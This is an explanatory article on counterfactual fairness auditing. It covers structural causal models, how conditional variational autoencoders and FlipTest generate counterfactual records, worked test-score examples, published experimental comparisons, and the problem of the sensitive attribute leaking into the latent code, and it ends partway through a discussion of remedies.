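# Generating counterfactual samples with conditional and causal variational autoencoders for fairness auditing

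## What a counterfactual fairness audit asks

A counterfactual fairness audit tests an automated decision system one person at a time. The auditor takes a real record, works out what it would have looked like had the person been of another race or sex, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. The characteristic being changed, such as race or sex, is called the sensitive attribute and written A. Causal inference defines what "would have looked like" means, and auditors use machine learning to generate the altered record when nobody knows exactly how A affects the rest of the record.

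Majumdar's master's thesis, *On Computing Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, gives the example of Jacob, a black man whom a law school rejected with an entrance test score of 55 and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3. A counterfactual fairness audit asks whether the school would have accepted him had he been white. The auditor cannot answer this directly from the school's files, because they record only the decision made about Jacob as a black applicant. The files may include white applicants with the same test score and grade average, but if race affects schooling and test results, those applicants may have reached the same numbers from quite different starting points. The auditor therefore needs an account of how Jacob's own scores came about.

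### Structural causal models and the three steps

That account takes the form of a structural causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017), which introduced the criterion behind these audits, follows Judea Pearl in defining such a model as a triple (U, V, F). V contains the observed variables, here A and the person's other features X. U contains the exogenous variables, which are unrecorded background causes that no variable in V influences. F contains one equation for each observed variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and some part of U. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the model into a graph, which must have no loops. Any variable reachable from A along the arrows is a descendant of A. If race affects which school a child attends and the school affects the test score, then school and score are both descendants of race, while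 age is not.

An intervention on A deletes whatever equation determines A, puts a constant such as A = 0 in its place, and leaves every other equation alone. (Whether race or sex is the kind of thing anyone could intervene on is a matter of controversy.) Since U and the equations together fix every observed variable, the modified equations give the values that everything else would have had. Kusner and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps:

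1. Abduction: start from a prior distribution for U and use the person's record to work out which values of U are compatible with it, and how probable each is.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value.
3. Prediction: run the modified equations forward, using the U from the abduction step.

A one-variable example shows all three. Suppose a school admits on a single test, with a pass mark of 68, and that scores arise as

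X = 60 − 6A + 10U,

where U follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with A = 1 scores 64 and fails. For abduction, put her numbers into the equation: 64 = 60 − 6 + 10U, so U = 1. Whatever U sums up (preparation, aptitude, luck on the day), she is one standard deviation above the average in it. For action, set A = 0. For prediction, compute 60 − 0 + 10 × 1 = 70. That is above 68, so she would have passed, and the audit has found a decision that depends on her group.

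Every applicant with A = 1 who scored between 62 and 68 would also have scored six points more and passed. These applicants have U between 0.8 and 1.4 and make up about 13% of the group.

Abduction was easy in the test-score example because the background term U is added on. It cancels, so 64 + 6 gives 70 without computing U. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, work through a law school model of the same additive kind, in which grades and entrance scores both depend on race and sex. The background terms cancel there too, so the counterfactual grade is the actual grade plus the coefficient on race times the change in race, plus the coefficient on sex times the change in sex.

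Often the record does not fully determine U. In another law school model, Kusner and colleagues suppose that a student's unobserved knowledge affects the grade average, the entrance score and the first-year law school grade. Each of these also depends on race and sex and has its own randomness, so two students with identical records could differ in knowledge. Abduction therefore returns a probability distribution over knowledge instead of a single number, and prediction returns a distribution of counterfactual records.

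### The definition of counterfactual fairness

For this reason the formal criterion compares distributions. Write Ŷ for the audited model's prediction. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take.

Both sides condition on the person's actual features and actual group, which appear after the vertical bar. Abduction infers U from these values, even on the right-hand side, where A takes a new value. The subscript A←a′ is the intervention, and Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the audited model's prediction for the record that the modified equations produce. On the left, the subscript sets A to the value it already had, which gives the actual prediction. The equality has to hold for every y, so the whole distribution of predictions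 must be the same on both sides, not just the average. For the applicant with 64 points, the probability of passing is 0 on the left and 1 on the right.

The pass rule in that example uses only the score, not A, but it still fails the criterion because the score is a descendant of A. Removing race or sex from a model's inputs, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, therefore does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. A lemma in their paper shows that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it is computed only from variables that are not descendants of A, which always include U. A school that admitted everyone with U of at least 0.8 would satisfy the definition. To apply this rule to scores, the school would need A as an input, because the pass mark would be 68 for applicants with A = 0 and 62 for those with A = 1.

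Kusner and colleagues find the same reversal in a car insurance example. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices using a linear prediction of accidents from car colour alone charges that group more. Adding race to the regression makes the prediction counterfactually fair, because the coefficient on race cancels the part of the colour preference that is due to race.

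Kusner and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small audit on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They fitted the model with knowledge as a hidden variable, generated data from it under the students' observed race and sex and again under altered values, and compared the distributions of predicted first-year grades. When race changed, the distributions differed for a predictor that used every feature and, to a lesser degree, for one that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either predictor because, according to the fitted weights, sex had almost no effect on grades or entrance scores. For the experiment, they openly assume that the fitted model is true.

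### Questions that resemble it

Demographic parity is the best-known statistical criterion of fairness, and it needs no causal model. It requires the predictions to have the same distribution in each group: P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1). In the test-score example, about 21% of applicants with A = 0 reach 68 points, compared with 8% of those with A = 1, so the single pass mark violates parity too. With the adjusted marks of 68 and 62, about 21% of each group pass, which satisfies both criteria.

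Despite that agreement, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that a predictor can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other. Silva was one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter had argued in a 2023 conference paper that the two criteria are essentially the same.

His main counterexample also applies to the test scores. Suppose each person has two background values, one that governs her score if A = 0 and one that governs it if A = 1, and that these have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being identical. The adjusted pass marks still admit 21% of each group, so parity holds. The applicant with 64 points passes, since her group's pass mark is 62. If she had belonged to the other group, her score would have followed a distribution centred on 65 with a standard deviation of about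 8.7. She would have had roughly a 36% chance of reaching that group's pass mark of 68, so her prediction depends on her group even though the admission rates match.

A model can be counterfactually fair and still have different prediction rates across groups if it relies on something that is correlated with A but not caused by it. For example, one racial group in a population may be younger than another. A model that predicts from age alone is then counterfactually fair with respect to race, but its prediction rates differ between the groups.

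Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, yet show no average effect of A. They therefore insist on a criterion that applies to individuals.

Confusing a counterfactual with an attribute flip is more common and more damaging to audits. In a flip, the auditor changes the recorded value of A and leaves every other entry unchanged. The applicant with A = 1 and X = 64 becomes one with A = 0 and X = 64. The flip cannot change her failing result because the pass rule does not take A as an input. A flip can detect direct use of the sensitive attribute, but it misses any influence through the attribute's descendants.

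Flipping the protected attribute is nevertheless standard practice. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, review the fairness testing literature and find that methods generally create test pairs this way, including those designed to make the starting record realistic. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, describe the problem this causes in credit data. If an applicant's race is changed but the zip code is kept, the result in a segregated city may be a combination that rarely occurs in the real population. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, consider a man of 27 with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of getting a loan, and ask what his chance would have been as a woman. Gender affects job opportunities, so his female counterpart would probably have a different income, and changing only the gender in his record does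 not describe her.

Some of the confusion comes from loose definitions. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) attributes counterfactual fairness to Kusner and colleagues but describes it as "keeping all other non-protected attributes constant". *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), on insurance pricing, similarly compares two policyholders who differ only in the sensitive feature. Both describe a flip, which changes the protected attribute A and nothing else, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on A.

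Flipping A gives the right answer when A has no descendants among the features. Dahal and Kacker's tool uses a version of this rule, flipping the attribute when its statistical association with the other columns is weak and using a trained network otherwise. This is a reasonable shortcut, but association is a rough guide to influence, since two variables can be associated without either causing the other.

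Another substitute is to look for a real person in the other group. Popoola and Sheppard pair each loan applicant with the nearest member of the opposite group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome, but they do not claim that the match is causally valid. The test-score example shows why this disclaimer is needed. Matching on the score pairs the applicant who has 64 points with someone who has A = 0 and also 64 points, but whose U is 0.4 while hers is 1. The match holds the score fixed and lets the background differ, whereas a counterfactual would keep her background fixed and let the score change.

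Finally, counterfactual explanations have little in common with counterfactual fairness audits beyond the name. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them as a way of telling people why a computer had turned them down. In their example, an applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to a loan. To find such an explanation, an algorithm searches for the altered record closest to the original that gives the desired decision. For the failed applicant, the explanation is that 68 points would have been enough. This method fixes the outcome and looks for a change in the inputs, whereas an audit fixes the change in A and looks at the outcome. Wachter and colleagues draw this contrast with Kusner's work themselves, and they deliberately use no causal model.

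A counterfactual explanation can provide evidence of bias. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives an example from a version of the law school data, in which two black students would have had an average predicted score if their entrance results had been higher and they had been white. This shows that the model's treatment of them depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race because, as the paper also notes, an explanation reports only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

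### The variational autoencoder

In the test-score example, abduction took one line of algebra because the equation was known and had only one unknown. With a dozen features and unknown equations, the auditor has to learn from data both how hidden causes produce records and how to infer the hidden causes from a record. Zuo and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder for models in which the background terms are not simply added. Its two neural networks learn these two tasks together. Kingma and Welling published the design in 2014, and their *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) is the standard account of it.

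In the model, every record arises in two stages. The first stage draws a short list of numbers, the latent variable Z, from a fixed, simple distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal in each coordinate. In the second stage, a neural network called the decoder turns Z into a probability distribution over records, p(X | Z), and the record X is drawn from it. Z is a construct of the model that never appears in the data, and in an audit it stands in for the exogenous variables U. A trained decoder can also produce new, artificial records from random values of Z.

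Working backwards from a record to Z is harder. The exact distribution of Z given a record, called the posterior, is p(Z | X) = p(X, Z) / p(X). The denominator is a sum over every value Z might have taken, and there is no practical way to compute it when the decoder is a neural network. So a second network, the encoder, learns to approximate the posterior. It takes a record and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of Z, which define a normal distribution q(Z | X), the approximate posterior. The same encoder is used for every record, so abduction for a new person takes one pass through the network.

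Training needs a single objective for both networks. Ideally it would be log p(X), the log-probability the model gives to the data, but that contains the sum nobody can compute. Kingma and Welling take the average of log p(X) over values of Z drawn from the encoder, which changes nothing since log p(X) does not involve Z, and rewrite it as two pieces:

log p(X) = ELBO + KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z | X)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The first piece therefore never exceeds log p(X). Since p(X) also goes by the name of evidence, the first piece is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Unlike log p(X) itself, it can be estimated, because it comes down to

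ELBO = E_q[log p(X | Z)] − KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z)).

The first term measures reconstruction by how probable the decoder makes the original record, on average, when Z is drawn from the encoder's distribution for that record. For numerical features with normal errors, this is, up to a constant, minus the squared distance between the record and its reconstruction, divided by twice the error variance. The second term penalizes the encoder's distribution for straying from the prior. Without it, the encoder could give every record its own tiny region of the latent space, with nothing in between, and, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, decoding a point from an empty region gives meaningless output. This matters to an auditor who changes something about a person and decodes again.

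The test scores show how the terms trade off. Take only the applicants with A = 1, whose scores follow 54 + 10U, and suppose the decoder has learned exactly this line, with a normal error of standard deviation 2 around it. For a score of 64 the exact posterior of Z is normal with mean 0.96 and standard deviation 0.20. (The mean falls a little short of 1 because the decoder puts part of the score down to error.) Three possible encoders do as follows on this record:

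| What the encoder returns for a score of 64 | Reconstruction term | Penalty | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.96, s.d. 0.20 (the exact posterior) | −2.1 | 1.6 | −3.7 |
| Mean 0, s.d. 1 (the prior, ignoring the score) | −26.6 | 0 | −26.6 |
| Mean 1, s.d. 0.001 (near-certainty) | −1.6 | 6.9 | −8.5 |

The value −3.7 equals log p(X) for this record, which is the highest value any encoder can reach. An encoder whose output doesn't depend on the record has no penalty but reconstructs the record badly. A nearly deterministic encoder reconstructs it slightly better than the exact posterior does, but has a much larger penalty.

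Each training step takes a small batch of records, runs the encoder, draws a value of Z for each record, runs the decoder, and adjusts both networks slightly in the direction that raises the ELBO. A random draw has no slope to follow back to the encoder, so the reparameterization trick draws standard normal noise separately and computes Z as the mean plus the standard deviation times the noise. The encoder's outputs then enter through ordinary arithmetic. Kingma and Welling point out that as the ELBO rises, the decoder tends to give the data higher probability and the encoder tends to come closer to the exact posterior.

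### Why auditors want a learned generator

An auditor who knew the correct structural equations would not need these methods, but auditors almost never know them, and small mistakes in the equations can reverse a finding. If the auditor in the test-score example had believed that membership of the disadvantaged group lowered a score by three points instead of six, the counterfactual score would have been 67. The applicant would have failed with either her actual or her counterfactual score, so the audit would have found no unfairness in how the school's rule treated her.

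Even the graph, which shows only which variables influence which, is hard to get right. Algorithms can infer one from data, but Dahal and Kacker consider them error-prone and dependent on human experts to correct the results, which makes them laborious to apply to each new dataset. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) regard the need for a known causal model as the main limitation of causal approaches to fairness. They warn that a graph which wrongly treats some feature as independent of the sensitive attribute can lead to "fairwashing", in which a biased model is wrongly certified as fair.

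Majumdar's thesis measures how much wrong equations distort counterfactuals. It uses simulated data for which the true counterfactuals are available, including a set modelled on COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. When a defendant's race was changed from black to white, the average error in the counterfactual features was 0.035 with equations of the correct form, 0.17 with linear equations, and 0.06 with a variational autoencoder that received no equations. These are simulations, and the autoencoder still relied on coarse causal assumptions: nothing in the data causes A, A affects some of the features, and the hidden factors are independent of A. An auditor needs to know much less to make these assumptions than to specify a full set of equations.

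The plain autoencoder cannot generate these counterfactuals because it has no separate input for A. It encodes information about the person's group into Z along with everything else in the record, so the auditor has no separate value of A to change before decoding. The conditional version gives A to both the encoder and the decoder as a separate input.

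## How a conditional variational autoencoder generates a counterfactual

Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, designed the conditional variational autoencoder for problems in which one input has many acceptable outputs. In one experiment, they gave it a quarter of a handwritten digit and had it fill in the rest. An ordinary neural network produced a single blurry completion, while theirs produced varied, more realistic ones, including some that completed a 3 as a 5.

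Fairness auditors use the same design with different variables. The input is the sensitive attribute A, the output is the rest of the record, X, and the latent variable Z accounts for the differences between people who have the same A. Training raises a version of the ELBO in which everything except the prior is conditional on A:

log p(X | A) ≥ E_{q(Z|X,A)}[log p(X | Z, A)] − KL(q(Z | X, A) ‖ p(Z)).

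Sohn and colleagues derive the bound the same way as for the plain autoencoder. In their original design the prior also depends on the input, but they note that one can drop this dependence and use a single p(Z).

An auditor needs all groups to share one prior over Z. If each group had its own prior, Z = 1 could describe an average member of one group and an exceptional member of another, so keeping Z the same while changing the group would not keep the person's background fixed.

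The decoder receives A directly, without a penalty, but any information the encoder puts into Z is penalized. Training therefore discourages the encoder from repeating A in Z, although some information about A may still leak into Z.

### The algorithm

Majumdar turns the trained networks into a counterfactual generator as follows:

1. Train the encoder and decoder on real records, each with its true value of A. The audited model plays no part in this.
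2. Encode the person's record x together with the true value a. This gives a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of Z.
3. Draw a value z from that distribution.
4. Replace a with a′ at the decoder only.
5. Decode z and a′ into a new record.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and run the audited model on each new record.

Majumdar's project page, *Generating Counterfactuals for Causal Fairness*, writes the result as an integral. In the notation used here, the estimated distribution of the counterfactual record is

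P(X_{A←a′} = x′ | X = x, A = a) ≈ ∫ p(x′ | z, a′) q(z | x, a) dz.

The factor q(z | x, a) is the abduction step, because it gives the background values compatible with the person's actual record. Replacing a with a′ in the other factor is the action step, and the resulting p(x′ | z, a′) gives the prediction. The integral averages over all values of z, and the repeated draws estimate it.

If the decoder has learned the correct line with the same error as before (standard deviation 2), the encoder returns a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.20 for the applicant with 64 points. Decoding with A = 0 gives scores centred on 69.6 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and about 72% of them reach the pass mark of 68. The true counterfactual is exactly 70, which is a certain pass. The decoder's error term spreads out the generated scores and makes their centre slightly too low.

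Changing A at the encoder as well would give the wrong counterfactual. A score of 64 is only slightly above average for someone with A = 0, so the encoder would return a mean of 0.38. The decoder would then produce 63.8, almost her original score, and the audit would effectively just flip A.

Drawing z from the prior would also be wrong, because the result would describe a random white applicant instead of Jacob's counterpart. Sohn and colleagues draw from the prior when they make predictions because they do not yet know the output, but an auditor already has the whole record.

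The encoder can only return a normal distribution, which may fit badly if two quite different backgrounds could have produced the same record. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) replaces it with a neural network that can represent distributions of any shape, and trains that network with a loss suited to discrete, continuous or mixed data.

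### Numbers and categories in the same record

Most records auditors use contain both numbers, such as age, and categories, such as occupation. For a numerical feature, the decoder returns the mean of a normal distribution. The training loss on Majumdar's project page divides the squared difference between the record and its reconstruction by σ², where the user chooses σ. With a larger σ, more of each value counts as noise, which pulls the decoded values towards the average.

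A neural network cannot take the word "nurse" as an input, so the auditor uses one-hot coding, which gives each occupation its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The decoder returns a probability for every occupation. The loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true occupation. For a nurse's record, the loss is 0.22 if the decoder gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

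Dahal, Kacker and colleagues normalize the numerical features, then train their own autoencoder on the sum of squared error for those features and cross-entropy for the categorical ones. In a loss with σ, σ also sets the weight of the numerical features relative to the categorical ones, because it divides only the squared errors. An auditor who makes σ very small may get accurate ages but inaccurate occupations.

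The auditor must then turn the decoder's probabilities back into a single category, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random, and both methods have drawbacks. Suppose changing a man's sex lowers the probability that he is a manager from 0.60 to 0.51. If the auditor takes the most probable occupation, the man remains a manager and the counterfactual doesn't show the drop. If the auditor draws at random, the occupation changes in 49% of draws, but it would have changed in 40% of them without changing his sex. The auditor can separate the effect of A from this noise by taking many draws under both the original and the changed value of A and comparing the two sets.

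### What a single latent variable assumes

Kusner and colleagues' law school model needs a separate equation for each grade and score. Majumdar's graph for the COMPAS reoffending score contains race, age, juvenile felonies and misdemeanours, prior offences, the crime, the risk score and two hidden factors. The autoencoder doesn't need this detail because the audit changes only the sensitive attribute, A.

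Suppose race affects schooling, S = f(A, U₁), and both race and schooling affect a test score, X = g(S, A, U₂). Putting the equation for S into the equation for X gives

X = g(f(A, U₁), A, U₂),

which depends only on A and the background terms. The decoder has to learn just this combined function, with Z in place of U₁ and U₂. It then reproduces the total effect of race but cannot separate the part that passes through schooling. An auditor who considers one route acceptable and the other discriminatory needs more causal assumptions, and Majumdar leaves such definitions of fairness to later work.

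The shortcut requires that A have no causes in the model. Majumdar argues that sensitive attributes are intrinsic to a person and so belong at the start of the graph. That is plausible for sex at birth but not for disability, which dangerous work such as mining can cause. Suppose half of the disabled workers in a dataset are miners, compared with 10% of the others, and miners earn £10,000 a year more than everyone else. Disabled workers then earn £4,000 more on average even if disability has no effect on pay. The decoder learns only this association, so it lowers a disabled worker's pay when the auditor removes the disability.

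Kusner and colleagues suggested that anything that causes a protected attribute should typically be protected too. Silva later wrote that this was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness, and that deciding what to protect is a value judgement. Mining distorts the comparison whether or not occupation is protected. To correct this, the auditor would have to give occupation to both networks as a separate input and hold it fixed while changing disability.

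The background variables U must also be independent of A. Since the prior p(Z) is the same for everyone, the model attributes any overall difference between groups to A. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) shows that the way people enter a dataset can violate this independence, even when A is sex, which is close to random at birth.

In the test-score example, suppose the school trains the generator only on students it admitted, all of whom scored at least 68. Students in the disadvantaged group (A = 1) needed U of at least 1.4 to reach that score, while the others needed only 0.8. The average U among admitted students is 1.85 in the disadvantaged group and 1.37 in the other. Their average scores differ by about one point instead of six, and a generator built on the assumption of equal backgrounds would reproduce only that one point as the effect of group membership.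 According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, comparisons between groups remain valid after selection only if the selection satisfies a condition resembling counterfactual fairness. An auditor who suspects the school of unfair admissions has little reason to expect its student records to meet that condition.

Finally, features that A does not influence must not change. Majumdar's graph separates these features from those that A affects, but the decoder regenerates both kinds. When race changes, the decoder will preserve age only if age has the same distribution in every racial group. If one group is younger, the decoder will change a person's age along with their race, and auditors of a model that uses age will attribute the result to race.

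The auditor can prevent this by copying the unaffected features from the original record, but only if they identify those features correctly. Adult is a set of American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Dahal and colleagues find that the column most closely associated with sex in Adult is relationship, which includes the values husband and wife. Copying that column would produce records of women listed as husbands. If the decoder changes it instead, and wives are rarer among the women in the data than husbands are among the men, many husbands will become unmarried women, though being a woman would not have prevented them from marrying.

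Even when these assumptions hold, two generators can fit the data equally well and give different counterfactuals for the same person.

### FlipTest

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) makes no causal assumptions. To audit a model for sex discrimination, it pairs women with men so that the total distance across all pairs is as small as possible. This is a form of optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while minimizing the total distance moved.

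An exact matching pairs only the people in the sample, and Black and colleagues found that it changed drastically from one sample to the next. They therefore approximate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a woman's record x into a man's, and the discriminator D learns to give higher values to generated men than to real ones. G minimizes

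(1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x)),

where c is the distance between a woman and her counterpart (the square of the summed absolute differences) and λ is its weight. The D term pushes the generated men to resemble real ones. The distance term keeps each of them close to the woman he came from.

The auditor then runs the audited model on each pair and collects the women whose result differs from their counterpart's, which Black and colleagues call the flipset. A "transparency report" ranks the features by how much and how consistently they differ between the flipset and its counterparts. In one experiment with artificial data, a hiring model hired 27% of men and 30% of women, so it looked nearly fair. But of 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 tended to have short hair and the 1,215 long hair, because the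 model used hair length as a proxy for sex. When Black and colleagues mapped a distribution to itself, which should produce no flips, errors in the mapping still put about 3% of the data in each flipset.

Optimal transport gives the correct counterfactual for the test scores. With a single feature, it matches people of equal rank, which adds six points to every score in the disadvantaged group and turns 64 into 70. It can go wrong when the groups differ for reasons that A did not cause. For example, if one racial group is younger, optimal transport makes its members older, because the generated records must match the other group's age distribution.

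Black and colleagues do not present their matches as counterfactuals, and they consider this an advantage because a causal test could miss illegal discrimination. Disparate impact law in the United States and indirect discrimination law in the United Kingdom do not require that the protected attribute cause the disadvantage.

Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with Kusner and colleagues' causal model on the law school data, using a classifier that predicts whether a student will finish in the top half of the class. Changing race from black to white improved the prediction for 811 students under the causal model and 835 under FlipTest, and worsened it for no one under either method. Black and colleagues call the results nearly identical. But the black applicants in FlipTest's flipset tended to have higher grades and entrance scores than those in the causal model's, so the two methods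 agree more on how many people the classifier disadvantages than on who they are.

### Majumdar's study

Majumdar compared the conditional autoencoder with FlipTest and with explicit causal models. The results are in the slides for Majumdar's thesis colloquium at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in April 2021.

To measure errors, Majumdar computed the true counterfactuals from assumed equations, because no real dataset contains them. Two datasets were entirely synthetic, one with non-linear relationships and one in which the background term was not simply added on. The other two were semi-synthetic, with causal graphs from earlier papers on law school admissions and COMPAS. For each dataset, Majumdar changed race from black to white and averaged the absolute difference between the generated and true counterfactual features.

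The comparison included an "ideal" causal model, whose equations had the correct form, and a "linear" one, which assumed straight-line relationships. Both used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of repeated random sampling, to infer the background variables.

| Data | Conditional autoencoder | FlipTest | Linear causal model | Ideal causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.033 ± 0.007 | 0.035 ± 0.012 | 0.0035 ± 0.0005 |
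| Synthetic, non-additive | 0.021 ± 0.001 | 0.042 ± 0.004 | 0.023 ± 0.005 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |
| Law school | 0.25 ± 0.011 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 0.06 ± 0.012 | 0.12 ± 0.016 | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.035 ± 0.018 |

On the COMPAS-based data, the autoencoder's error was about half of FlipTest's and a third of the linear model's, but about 70% higher than the ideal model's. The effect of wrong equations on error varied widely between datasets. The linear model's error was ten times the ideal model's on the non-linear synthetic data, but almost equal to it on the non-additive data.

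The autoencoder beat the ideal model on the law school data, which is odd because the ideal model had equations of the correct form. The error measure may explain this. The law school equations include random noise, and an average prediction usually has a smaller absolute error than a random draw, even one from the right distribution. If the autoencoder's output was closer to an average, it would have scored better without describing the individuals more faithfully.

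All of these errors are measured against equations in which A has no causes and the hidden factors are independent of A, as the autoencoder assumes. The experiment therefore tests whether the autoencoder can recover counterfactuals when its assumptions are true. It cannot show that the assumptions are true of real defendants or students, and Majumdar lists cases where the assumptions fail among the subjects for further study.

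Majumdar next audited a regression model that predicts COMPAS risk scores. A typical question was whether a black defendant with a predicted risk of 9 would have received a different prediction if he had been white. Changing race from black to white lowered the predicted risk, so Majumdar concluded that the model was biased against black defendants. The autoencoder's audit closely matched the one based on the true causal model, while FlipTest's did not.

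In *Counterfactual Data Generation using VAEs*, a poster on the same method, Majumdar, Lahoti and colleagues audited a classifier trained on the Adult data. The classifier predicted a high income for 25.34% of the men but only 6.32% of their generated female counterparts, so the prediction must have changed from high to low for at least 19% of the men. The poster describes this as bias against women. But Adult is real data with no known counterfactuals, so the drop could partly come from changes the generator should not have made, such as turning husbands into unmarried women.

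Majumdar also used the latent variable Z to build a fairer predictor. Kusner and colleagues' lemma implies that a model that uses only background variables is counterfactually fair, so a model trained on Z should be too, provided that Z contains no information about A. Majumdar trained four models to predict first-year law school grades and measured each model's unfairness as the average absolute difference between its predictions for a student's record and for the true counterfactual.

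| Inputs to the predictor | Prediction error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including A | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All features except A | 1.04 | 0.58 |
| U, inferred with the ideal causal model | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| Z, from the conditional autoencoder | 1.12 | 0.01 |

Leaving out race and sex removed less than half of the unfairness. Using Z removed almost all of it but increased the prediction error by 12%. The equation for first-year grades includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, so no model could have reduced the error much below 1.00. The result is good evidence that Z can substitute for U on these data, because the counterfactuals in the test came from the causal equations and not from the autoencoder. FlipTest can't be used directly to build such a predictor, because it maps one record to another without inferring a latent variable.

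Dahal and colleagues later tested the conditional autoencoder against their own tool, TabChange, on six real datasets and one synthetic one. They identified regularities in each dataset and checked whether the generated records satisfied them. When they changed sex in the Adult dataset, all of the conditional autoencoder's records satisfied the regularities, but their average distance from the originals was 3.47, compared with 2.75 for TabChange's. Dahal and colleagues attribute the extra distance to leakage. On census data about public health coverage, the conditional autoencoder's records were closer to the originals, with an average distance of 2.34 compared with 4.52 for TabChange's.

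A counterfactual can be close to the original record and still be wrong. In one-hot coding, flipping only a two-valued attribute changes two columns by 1 each, which puts the new record √2, or about 1.41, from the original. No record with that attribute changed can be closer. On COMPAS, TabChange flips only race because it finds only weak associations in that dataset. Dahal and colleagues count a record as valid if it obeys the regularities and is at least as close to the original as any competing method's record. All of TabChange's records meet this criterion, compared with 12.2% of the conditional autoencoder's. If race does affect the other features, as Majumdar's COMPAS simulation assumes, TabChange scores well on this criterion by leaving out changes that the counterfactual requires.

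## Keeping the sensitive attribute out of the latent variable

A conditional autoencoder can reconstruct every test score perfectly and still generate useless counterfactuals. Suppose the encoder computes Z = (X − 60)/10 and the decoder computes X = 60 + 10Z, ignoring its input A. An applicant from the disadvantaged group (A = 1) who scored 64 gets a code of 0.4, which the decoder turns back into 64 whichever group the auditor enters, so she fails both times. Every other applicant's score also stays the same, so the audit finds no unfairness, although 13% of her group would have passed had they belonged to the other one.

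The cause is leakage, meaning that information about A remains in Z. The true background term U averages 0 in both groups, but these codes average 0 when A = 0 and −0.6 when A = 1, because they encode the six points that the decoder should have accounted for through A.

The ELBO's penalty for straying from the prior discourages leakage only weakly. With the decoder error of standard deviation 2 from the earlier example and the best possible encoder for each version, the average ELBO in the disadvantaged group is −3.72 for the correct decoder and −3.89 for the leaky one. For the applicant with 64 points, the leaky version has the higher ELBO (−3.3 against −3.7), since 64 is closer to 60 than to 54. If the leakage is partial, so that the decoder learns an effect of three points and the codes absorb the other three, it lowers the average ELBO in her group by only 0.04, but her counterfactual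 score is 67 and the audit again misses the unfairness. Halving the leak halves the error in the counterfactual but reduces the drop in the ELBO to a quarter, so maximizing the ELBO provides little pressure to remove the last of the leak.

In theory, a perfectly trained model has no leakage, because averaging the exact posterior over all the records in a group gives the prior, which is the same for every group. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018) make this argument in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, but report that the codes of trained conditional autoencoders often correlate strongly with the attribute. They suspect that imperfect optimization and the limits of the networks cause this correlation.

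*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses the law school data to test a predictor of first-year grades based only on the inferred background variable, Z. When Z came from an autoencoder, the difference between the predictions for black and white students was still 69% of the original model's. When Z came from Kusner and colleagues' causal model, the figure was 0.15%. This predictor's outputs can differ between groups only if Z does, so the autoencoder's codes must have contained a good deal of information about race.

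The simplest remedy is to multiply the ELBO's penalty by a number greater than 1. This discourages the encoder from storing information in Z, whether about A or anything else. At the extreme, the encoder returns the prior for everyone. Leakage is then zero, but the applicant's counterfactual is a random member of the other group, who has a 21% chance of passing. *CEPAE* (2026), a study of counterfactuals for time series, finds that a heavier penalty or a smaller latent space severely damages reconstruction and, as a result, the counterfactuals.

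A better remedy removes information about A and leaves the rest. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) states the aim in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the encoder sees only X, then

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A).

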